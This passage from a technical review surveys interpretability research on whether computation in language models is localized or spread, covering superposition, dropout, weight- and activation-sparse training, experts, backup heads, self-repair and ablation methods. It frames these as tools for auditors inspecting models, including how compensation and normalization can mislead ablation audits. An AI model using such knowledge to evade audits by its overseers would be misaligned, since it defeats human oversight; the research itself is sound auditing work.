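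Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*. They divide a task into subtasks that compete for neurons. In their toy experiments, each subtask kept the same share of the neurons as the network grew, and the loss on a subtask was inversely proportional to its number of neurons. If ten equal subtasks share 1,000 neurons, each has 100. In a network ten times as wide, each has 1,000, so causation is more diffuse.

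That calculation holds the list of subtasks fixed. If the wider network also learns ten times as many subtasks, each still has 100 neurons and causation is no more diffuse. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the number of things a model learns grows as fast as its number of neurons. It clearly doesn't when the model is trained on a small set of images, but it may well for a frontier model in its first pass over trillions of tokens. Even then, very common skills could still gain spare neurons.

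### Superposition and interference

A network layer can also store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard account. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French, and each feature has its own direction in the layer's space. The layer's activity is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A layer of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores more features than that, some directions overlap. A later component that reads one feature then also picks up a little of others, an unwanted signal called interference.

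The smallest example stores two features in one dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. When only one feature is present, the sign identifies it, but when both are present they cancel and the network detects neither. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, they cancel in only one of every 10,000 inputs, so the network stores twice as many features with very few errors. The method works because most features are absent from most inputs.

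Extra width reduces interference. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy models to compress many features into *m* dimensions and then recover them. When nearly all the features had a direction, the average squared overlap among the well-represented ones fell in proportion to 1/*m*, and the loss did too over a wide range of feature frequencies. They found roughly the same relation between width and overlap in four families of open language models. For Kimi K3's residual stream, which has 7,168 dimensions, this relation implies a typical overlap of about 0.012, where 1 would mean identical directions.

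When features overlap less, an auditor can alter one and disturb the others less, so in this respect width localizes causation. But the benefit is uneven, because rarer features overlapped more than common ones in the toy models. If language models are similar, a rare unwanted behaviour might have few copies but still be hard to alter without disturbing other behaviours.

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found that a narrow toy model has no direction for some features, and that adding width lets it represent more of them. Past a critical width, every feature has a direction, and further width mainly reduces interference between features. The critical width grows roughly as *E* log(*n*/*E*), where *n* is the number of features and *E* is the average number present at once. For 10,000 features with 50 present on average, that is about 265 dimensions, ignoring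 a constant factor. Extra width did not produce duplicate copies of features above or below the critical width, but the toy model could hardly have produced any because it gives each feature exactly one direction.

Loss curves alone cannot show whether wider networks make more copies of the same computation or represent features in directions that overlap less. Song and colleagues' averaging account has loss falling in inverse proportion to the number of neurons that share a subtask, while the superposition account has it falling in inverse proportion to width because the overlaps shrink. Liu and colleagues argue that the averaging account applies mainly to networks with spare capacity, which language models lack.

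Weight decay complicates both accounts. The image classifiers developed copies only with weight decay, and Liu and colleagues' toy models had less superposition when weight decay was stronger. Weight decay may limit how many different features a network stores, leaving neurons free to duplicate the features that remain. This would explain both results, but neither set of experiments tested it.

The averaging argument depends on the number of neurons in a layer, while interference in the residual stream depends on the stream's dimensions. Only the number of neurons multiplied from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, so in theory each task in K3 can spread over more neurons but faces no less interference in the stream. But none of the toy models here routes inputs among experts, and routing could change both predictions.

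A network may also run out of neurons before it runs out of space in the residual stream. Shi and colleagues review a proof that, for certain families of logical tasks, a fixed-depth network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. If frontier models face a similar constraint, wider models would use their added neurons first for computations that narrower models could not perform, and causation would spread less than the averaging argument predicts.

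### Spread over neurons, localized as a direction

When features outnumber neurons, most features cannot have a neuron to themselves. For example, a feature's direction might give a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 neurons. When the feature is at full strength, each neuron's activity is 0.1. A later component reads the feature by multiplying each activity by 0.1 and adding the results, which gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If an auditor switches off one neuron, the reading falls only to 0.99.

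An auditor who knows the direction can instead subtract all the activity along it, which takes the reading from 1 to 0 in a single step. The same feature is as diffuse as model B when measured by neurons and as localized as model A when measured by directions.

Removing the direction also affects other features less than switching off all 100 neurons would. Either would erase the feature, but switching off the neurons would also erase part of everything else they help to store. Subtracting the direction reduces the reading of another feature only by the square of the overlap between the two features, or about 0.014% for an overlap of 0.012.

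A feature can spread over several neurons without any superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating both features' directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and do not interfere. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is therefore weak evidence that the layer has too few neurons for its features.

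Localizing causation to a single direction can also be trivial. At the end of a transformer, the difference between two logits always depends on one fixed direction, so removing that direction erases the difference in models A, B and C alike without showing how any of them reached the answer. A direction is informative only if it lies earlier in the network and represents something narrower than the answer itself. Even then, later components may restore the feature after the auditor removes it, which is another form of compensation.

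Auditors also have to find the direction. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Shi and colleagues point to experiments in which sparse autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the directions found, and the auditor still has to alter the activity along a direction and check that the behaviour changes as predicted.

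## Training experiments that change one factor

Comparing released models cannot show which training choice localizes causation. GPT-2 was trained with dropout and LLaMA apparently was not, but they also differ in size, data and architecture, any of which could affect how a model distributes its computation. A matched experiment trains several models identically except for one factor. If causation is consistently more localized in one of them across several random initializations, that factor is probably responsible.

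Matched experiments exist only for small models, because each comparison takes several complete training runs and some of the resulting models are worse by design. No developer would train a second DeepSeek-V4-Pro with dropout just to study how dropout changes where computation happens. The largest model in the main dropout experiment has 1.4 billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

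Even a matched experiment rarely changes only one thing, since most training choices also affect how capable the model is. Researchers can keep the rest of the recipe fixed and accept that one model will be more capable, or they can compare equally capable models, which may differ in size or training compute.

### Dropout on and off

Liu and colleagues varied only dropout for each model. They trained BERT, which predicts hidden words, at dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. They also trained Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token, at rates of 0 and 0.3. In other Pythia runs, they used "early dropout", which stops after 35% of training.

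The models without dropout did better on every measure. They had lower loss on unseen text, and the Pythia models without dropout were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in BLiMP, a test that covers 67 grammatical phenomena. After fine-tuning, BERT without dropout scored higher on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, and marginally higher on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was also worse than none. Liu and colleagues tried a rate of 0.15 on the larger Pythia model and found that it did less harm than 0.3 but still slowed learning.

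These results concern capability and say nothing about where in the model the computation happens. For that, Liu and colleagues turned to editing.

### Editing as an indirect test

They tried to overwrite facts in the BERT models. Their test set expresses each fact in several phrasings. They shuffled the answers within each type of fact, edited the model to give the new answers, and checked whether it also gave them in response to phrasings the editing had not used. They compared two editing methods.

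MEND changes the model's weights. It starts from the gradient, which indicates how each weight should move to make the new answer more likely. A small auxiliary network then converts the gradient and the activity entering the layer into a more selective change. This network learns to make the new answer likely without changing the answers to unrelated questions.

ReFT leaves the weights as they are and corrects the model's hidden state, the vector it computes at each token, while it processes the text. If *h* is that vector, ReFT replaces it with

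*h* + *R*ᵀ(*Wh* + *b* − *Rh*)

The rows of *R* are a few perpendicular directions. *Rh* is the state's current position along them, and *Wh* + *b* is the learned position ReFT moves it to. ReFT leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Liu and colleagues used four directions at each of four layers and applied the correction only to the first and last tokens.

With enough pretraining, MEND edits succeeded more often on the models without dropout, and the difference was highly significant across five random seeds. ReFT edits showed no significant difference.

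Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, because the model cannot rely on any one combination of features. An edit to one copy would then leave the others in place. This could also explain the ReFT result, because ReFT changes the state after any copies in earlier layers have written to it, so it may work without locating them.

The result is only weak evidence that training without dropout localizes causation. The models without dropout were also better language models, and a better model may connect different phrasings of a fact more reliably. An edit learned from some phrasings would then carry over to the rest wherever the model stored the fact. Even if the model stores only one copy of the fact, MEND can fail because the gradient is a poor guide. It can also change several copies at once.

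Editing also cannot show whether all such copies contribute in the normal run, as in model B, or some are dormant backups, as in model C. Measuring the copies' direct effects could show this, but Liu and colleagues did not measure them. They avoided activation probes and causal tracing because of evidence that such methods depend heavily on the input and do not locate knowledge cleanly.

### The missing test for backup heads

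Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Four years later, it appears that no one has published an experiment that counts backup heads in otherwise identical models trained with and without dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair without dropout, but we can't tell from their result how much dropout adds.

The experiment would now take fairly little work. Liu and colleagues released their trained models, and Gong and colleagues have already tried their method for finding backups on eight models besides GPT-2 small. Someone could run this method on the Pythia models at each dropout rate, using a task that all of them can do, and compare the results.

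Ordinary dropout may not give a clear answer, because it removes scattered features and rarely disables a whole attention head. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) describes randomly dropping entire heads during training, so that different subsets of heads have to do the same job. If simulating failures during training can produce backup heads, a model trained this way should have more of them than an otherwise identical model trained without DropHead.

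### Forcing most weights to zero

The clearest evidence that training can localize causation comes from a much more drastic change. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, zeroed all but the largest weights in every matrix. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages spreading a concept over more neurons than necessary.

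They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. They counted very small components that they call nodes. Each node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A connection is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

To find a circuit, the researchers gave each node an on/off switch and trained all the switches together to minimize a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that were off stayed at their average value over the training data. The researchers usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

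The circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with similar loss on ordinary code. Part of this gap comes from counting connections, since a circuit with the same number of nodes would have fewer connections in a model where most weights are zero. But some of the sparse model's circuits are tiny in both nodes and connections, such as the one for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

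Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuits were also necessary by ablating them and leaving the rest of the network running. Performance on the tasks fell severely. The rest of the network could not make up for the loss, so causation on these tasks was localized.

Even so, some redundancy survived in the circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested. Attention heads in two successive layers write nearly the same signal to the same dimension of the residual stream. When Gao and colleagues replaced the later signal with a rescaled copy of the earlier one, the model's loss rose less than a fifth as much as when they set the later signal to zero. They left the later signal out of their description of the circuit to keep it simple, so the published circuit is slightly more compact than the computation in the model.

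When Gao and colleagues made the model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and its circuits became smaller. Greater width therefore localized causation here, contrary to the averaging argument, but only because the number of connections was fixed. In ordinary training, that number grows as the layers widen. They also found that training on more tokens reduced the model's loss but generally made its circuits larger. Nobody has shown that dense models behave similarly, but if they do, the very long training runs behind current frontier models would make causation more diffuse.

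### The price of sparsity

At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but makes the model less capable. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as an equally capable dense one, because chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers but slow at picking out scattered nonzero ones. They do not expect such models ever to reach frontier capability. They also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which was still the limit a year later, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

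Weight-sparse training therefore shows what frontier models could look like if developers accepted the tradeoffs of localizing causation. No developer is doing so at frontier scale, so the results don't predict how frontier models will develop.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to study a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", simple maps that translate between the two models' activity before each attention and feed-forward block. The training rewarded predicting text well even when the computation started in one model, crossed a bridge and finished in the other.

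In one test, the researchers found a dimension in the sparse model that records which kind of quotation mark opened a string. They changed its value from double to single and sent the change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently has a direction that influences the same choice, but the test doesn't show that this direction is necessary or the only one.

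### How pruning can make a diffuse model look localized

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then checked whether the pruned circuits matched what the full models were doing, and often they did not. In one check, he invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". There was no reason for the full model to contain a circuit for the nonsense task, and pruning had assembled one from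 parts that did other things.

In another task, the model had to choose a pronoun that matched the gender of the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it and got almost all same-gender sentences wrong.

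The most relevant problem for measuring localization is that the final rescaling step can make a pruned model look more localized than the intact one. Take model B, in which thirty components write 0.1 each. If pruning keeps three of them, they write only 0.3 in total. But pruning also removes most of the rest of the residual stream, and the model divides the stream by its overall size before computing the scores. If that size has fallen to a tenth of its original value, the margin goes back up to 3.0. Three components then appear to do what thirty do in the intact model. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger.

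The reverse test reveals this error, because removing the same three components from the intact model B leaves a margin of 2.7. This makes Gao and colleagues' necessity result more convincing than their sixteenfold figure. Drori criticizes the pruning method, not sparse training, and leaves open whether the sparse models' advantage would remain with a better pruning method.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by switching off one weight at a time. For each weight, a language model wrote a short rule describing the inputs on which the weight mattered. The researchers then switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied, and checked on new text whether this restored the model's performance. The rule reliably passed this test for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in Drori's sparse model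 and 1.5% of those in its dense counterpart.

The sparse models also had many more weights whose individual removal noticeably raised the loss. This is a direct sign of localization at the level of weights, but some of it is inevitable because Drori's sparse model has about a fiftieth as many nonzero weights as the dense one. Each would therefore contribute more to the model's output even if training had changed nothing else.

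### Limiting activity instead of weights

A model can also be sparse in its activity, keeping all its weights but activating few neurons at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories, using the same random seed and data order. They varied the number of neurons per layer from 256 to 16,384 and let 8, 16, 32, 64 or all of them be active on each token.

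This grid separates the effect of width from that of sparsity. The researchers had a language model describe what each neuron responds to and then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. Guessing would score 0.5. For the dense model, the predictions scored 0.565 with 256 neurons per layer and 0.667 with 8,192. With 8,192 neurons but only eight active at a time, they scored 0.866. Width alone made neurons somewhat more specialized, and limiting how many were active at once had a much larger effect.

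In that last model, 11 neurons were enough to recover 95% of the original probability of the word "eat" at the end of a sentence about a hungry character. Switching off those 11 reduced the probability to a fifth. Across 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. These counts exclude attention, which stayed fully on. They are also small partly because the model is designed to have only eight active neurons per token in each of its five layers, which limits a ten-token prompt to 400 neurons.

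Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which had 8,192. A feature that had its own neuron in the sparse layer corresponded mainly to about 20 neurons in the dense one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original features. Fitting the same function into fewer neurons therefore made it more diffuse at the level of neurons. However, the experiment measured only which neurons were active together, and the dense layer had no limit on its activity as well as being narrower.

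Both kinds of sparse training start from scratch. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) showed in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that an existing model can also be made more localized. They gave GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a gate on every link through which an attention head can pass information from one token to another. They then trained the models further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near its original value.

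After retraining, GPT-2 used 0.22% of these links and OLMo 0.44%, while their losses rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50 and from 2.25 to about 2.29. The circuits that accounted for 90% of the models' preference for the right answer had up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. This is again a test of sufficiency, but it suggests that much of the spread in a dense model's attention is optional and that ordinary training does not penalize it. An auditor could not simply examine the sparse version in place of the original, because the retraining may have changed the behaviour under investigation as well as its circuit.

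Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to get small circuits without retraining the model. They approximate a weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones and treat each link between the two as a component. In models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, circuits built from these components needed fewer connections than circuits built from other methods' components to pass the same tests of sufficiency and necessity. The dense model's computation is nearly unchanged, so the smaller circuits here come from a better choice of components and not from a change in causation.

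### Experts in a toy model

No comparably controlled experiment has tested how routing affects causation in a full language model. The closest is a toy comparison by Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. Each of their networks receives 100 features, most of them absent from any given input, compresses them into a few dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. The networks divide the same 20 dimensions in different ways:

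| Network | Dimensions per expert | Experts used per input | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 (no experts) | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense network had the most superposition, and networks with more experts had less. The expert networks tended to represent no more than about one feature per dimension, while the dense network represented more. Features in different experts occupy separate spaces, so they cannot interfere with one another inside the experts.

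The dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately than the expert networks at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The expert networks had less superposition partly because they stored less. They also used at most a quarter as many dimensions on each input, so the comparison matches total parameters but not computation.

Chaudhari and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer to real models. Their networks have no attention, do not predict text, and receive independent artificial features. Each of Kimi K3's experts has thousands of neurons, while the experts in the toy comparison have between one and five dimensions. A real expert that large could contain a lot of superposition itself.

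Low superposition doesn't guarantee that a feature depends on one expert, either. In another experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks with ten experts each, in which each input went to only one expert. Of the 1,000 experts, 387 stored exactly one feature cleanly. When that feature was the only one present, the router chose the matching expert 67% of the time on average. When other features were also present, as they usually would be in real text, it chose that expert only 18% of the time. Switching off the matching expert would therefore leave more than four-fifths of these mixed inputs unaffected.

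## Ablation studies of individual models

Ablating part of a single finished model can show in detail how the rest of it responds. Most of this work follows from an unexpected result in GPT-2 small.

### The indirect-object task and the backup heads

Wang and colleagues' example about Mary and John comes from the indirect-object task, in which a model must name the person who receives something (the indirect object), not the person who gives it (the subject). A model can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any that occurs twice, here John, and giving the one that is left.

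In GPT-2 small, some attention heads detect a repeated name, and others use that signal to steer attention away from it. Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 then copy the remaining name to the output. Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to.

Most types of head in this circuit had several copies, so Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The margin fell by only 5%. When they measured direct effects again after the knockout, they found other heads writing the answer. They called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the subject, which is the wrong answer.

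Wang and colleagues suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, which trains a model to tolerate missing parts. They also argued that even without dropout, heads that do different jobs across all text can overlap on one narrow task, although training is unlikely to favour exact duplicates. Some of the redundancy may therefore come from studying such a narrow task.

When Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout on their own prompts, the margin fell from 2.57 to 2.29, and the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backup heads were already supplying about a fifth of the margin in the intact model, so this is a mixture of spread and compensation, somewhere between models B and C.

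### Compensation without dropout

McGrath and colleagues tested the dropout explanation on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout of features or layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they ablated each attention and feed-forward layer in turn at the last token, replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They measured compensation as the sum of the resulting changes in the direct effects of all later layers.

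When a middle layer was ablated, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, although they use the name mainly for cases where another attention layer takes over. The later layers' response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in how they changed. On average, though, the repair fell short of the loss at every layer past the 13th.

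The compensation had two sources. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the top token's score also lowered it less. Attention accounted for more of the compensation when early layers were ablated, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from the feed-forward layers. The most predictable compensation therefore came mostly from layers lowering the top token's score less, and few components took over the function of the ablated layer.

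McGrath and colleagues write that they disprove the dropout hypothesis, but they show only that compensation does not require dropout. They studied a different model and task from Wang and colleagues, and they removed whole layers rather than single heads, so dropout may still have given GPT-2 small some extra backup heads.

It is harder to explain why a model trained without dropout would be robust to ablation. Nobody ablates a model in normal use, so this robustness looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, which they call "natural dropout". A model that tolerates such failures would then do better. They stress that this is speculation, and they did not look for such breakages. If they are right, the move away from dropout removes only one of two pressures towards redundancy.

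### Repair that needs no reserve

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the effect. It examines head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers, on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour, copy suppression, accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

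In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", a word that has already appeared, so the negative heads suppress it. Removing the name movers leaves much less to suppress, so "Mary"'s score partly recovers even if no other head does anything new. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair in this task to the two negative heads. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which work differently.

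Copy suppression lowers the model's overall error on normal text, so training favors it even if no component ever fails. McDougall and colleagues also found evidence of it in models trained without dropout. To the extent that repair comes from heads like these, it involves no wasted capacity and is unlikely to disappear if developers stop using dropout.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied repair more broadly by ablating individual heads in several families of models, on text like the models' training data. Many heads in later layers showed repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effects were largest, but the repair was incomplete and very noisy. The model could restore almost all of a head's contribution on one token and little of it on another. Sometimes the model did better after the ablation.

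They concluded that repair probably has no single mechanism and identified two contributors. The first is a few neurons that oppose the head and do so less when it is removed, much like the negative name movers. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the last-layer neuron that contributed most to repair restored at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

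The second contributor is normalization, the rescaling of the residual stream just before the model computes its scores. If *S* is the scale in the intact model and *S*′ the scale after ablation, and nothing else responds, the change in a logit is

(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect

Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so *S*′ is smaller than *S* and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Without the head, the logit is (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the loss, with no later head or neuron involved.

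Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. Setting a head's output to zero often disturbs the scale more than replacing it with the head's output on other text, so an auditor who uses zeros may cause some of the repair they then measure.

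Rushing and Nanda also suggest a hypothesis, called iterative inference, to explain the backup heads. Each layer may reduce the error left in the draft answer held in the residual stream. Several heads can then do the same job, and the first to receive the signal for it does the job and clears the signal. If that head is missing, the signal remains for the next one. This fits the finding that the backup name movers also move names on ordinary text when nothing has been removed. But Rushing and Nanda noticed no such repair for some basic heads, including those that simply attend to the previous token, so the hypothesis can't cover every kind of head.

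### Ablation as a dose

A component that switches on after an ablation can produce the same final score as one that only stops counteracting the output. Deleting the main component gives just two measurements, before and after, which are not enough to distinguish these cases. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

The statements in their true-or-false task come in pairs that differ in one detail, which makes one true and the other false. For a chosen neuron, let *m* be the midpoint of its activity on the two statements, and let Δ be its activity on the other statement minus its activity on this one. At a dose of λ, they set the neuron to

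*a*(λ) = *m* − λΔ/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. At 0, its activity no longer differs between the two statements, and at −1, it has the activity it would normally have for the opposite statement.

An ordinary ablation also applies a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron's activity is 4 on the true statement and 0 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −1 on the true statement, a complete reversal, and a dose of 1 on the false statement, which changes nothing. An auditor who averages over both statements is therefore mixing two very different experiments. Replacing the activity with its average over a balanced set of statements gives a dose near 0 overall, but the dose on an individual pair can be far from 0.

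Ahmad and colleagues applied these doses to what they call the core, the one or two neurons that carry just over half of the verdict in each model. In Llama, reversing the core reduced the combined margin on true and false statements from 7.78 to 3.67. But in the three models for which they report the margins separately, the average verdict was still correct on both kinds of statement after the reversal, so the right answer usually doesn't depend on the core alone.

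### Counterweights and the dose law

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later components respond to the dose. They define a component's contribution *E* as the margin lost when it takes the activity it would have on the other statement, with the core's dose applied there too. For doses between −1 and 1, they found that the contribution is close to a straight line:

*E* = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope, γ, is how strongly it responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found a slope reliably different from zero in 68. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which they call counterweights, and positive in the other 16, which they call relays because these components pass on the core's signal.

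One neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model has an "own" value of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40, so it lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model. It lowers the margin by 0.39 when the core is neutral and by almost nothing when the core is reversed. Deleting the core therefore weakens the neuron's push against the answer by 0.40 logits, which someone who ran only that test could mistake for new support for the answer.

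The amount of repair differed greatly between models. Ahmad and colleagues overrode one prominent counterweight in each model while the core was reversed. This removed 31% of Gemma's surviving margin on true statements, but only 1.7% of Llama's. The models are similar in size, so size alone does not determine how much a single counterweight matters.

The straight line fits the response well but not exactly. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at three doses and used it to predict the response at two doses in between. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A slightly curved line fitted those points better, and the response levels off past a full reversal. The measurements are also averages over hundreds of prompts, so they could look smooth even if a component switched on at a different dose on each prompt.

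The choice of components also limits the result. Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "lie", so the ratio of counterweights to relays is specific to their sample. That sample would have excluded any reserve that doesn't write such words directly.

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using two of the name movers as the core. Of the ten later heads in the known circuit, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, about seven times the next steepest. Five of the other six were backup name movers. They conclude that the backup behaviour is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model.

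That conclusion is convincing for head 10.7 but goes too far for the backups, because a component can have a negative slope without opposing the answer. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has an "own" value of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model, 0.095 when the core is neutral, and 0.19 when the core is reversed. It meets the definition of a counterweight but behaves like the backup in model C, except that its contribution grows gradually. The backup name movers in Gong and colleagues' experiment likewise supported the right name before the knockout, and more strongly afterwards.

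The dose experiments are therefore good evidence that repair is usually graded, and that much of it comes from opposition that was present before the ablation. They do not show that reserves don't exist, and an auditor who examined only the intact model could easily miss one like the neuron in layer 24.

Strong coupling can be partly predicted from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions from which each later component reads. The better the two matched, the stronger the response tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. An auditor who had already found the core could use this comparison to decide which components to test first.

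### The disagreement over normalization

Rushing and Nanda report that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues find that it explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. The two figures come from different interventions and measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with unrelated output, which tends to shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its activity on the opposite statement, so the neuron still writes to the stream, which may even get longer. They accept that the rescaling effect occurs when a component is deleted, and recommend holding the scale fixed in that case.

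The 4.5% is also a share of the change in a single later component, and Ahmad and colleagues calculated it for one prominent counterweight in each of three models. Their best argument is that rescaling multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't explain why opposition turned into support in all three. But rescaling acts on everything in the stream at once. In Gemma, reversing the core amplified all remaining contributions on false statements by 8%, which is minor for any one neuron but could add up to a noticeable part of the repair across the whole model.

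Gong and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small fall between the two. When they held the normalization scale fixed while removing the name movers, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so normalization accounts for only part of the apparent repair there.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues call their method for finding backups conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The analyst supplies a primary set, such as the three name movers, and the method ranks all the other heads as possible backups:

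1. Run the intact model and record its logits and probabilities.
2. Switch off each candidate on its own and measure how much the logits change.
3. Switch off the whole primary set and record the logits as a new baseline.
4. With the primary set still off, switch off each candidate again and measure the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

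The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Changes to likely words therefore carry more weight, and adding the same amount to every logit has no effect. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer. In model C, removing the backup has no effect while the main component is intact but causes a loss of 2.1 logits once the main component is removed, so the backup gets a high score. A component that is irrelevant or matters equally in both conditions scores zero.

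Gong and colleagues checked whether the ranking put the eight known backups above the other 133 candidate heads in GPT-2 small. The score below is the probability that a random backup ranks above a random head from the other 133, so a random ranking would average 0.5.

| What the ranking uses | Score |
|---|---|
| Best method that examines only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
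| Growth in the effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |
| Growth in the effect, with normalization held fixed | 0.983 |

The subtraction helps, but the result also depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those at a similar depth to the name movers whose removal did about as much damage. Removing the 16 best-matching sets instead of the name movers gave an average score of only 0.40.

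The high scores slightly overstate how well the method works, because there are so few backups to find. On average precision, a stricter measure that rewards ranking the backups at the very top, CoAx scored 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best method that examines only the intact model. That is a large improvement, but a fair number of other heads still rank at the top.

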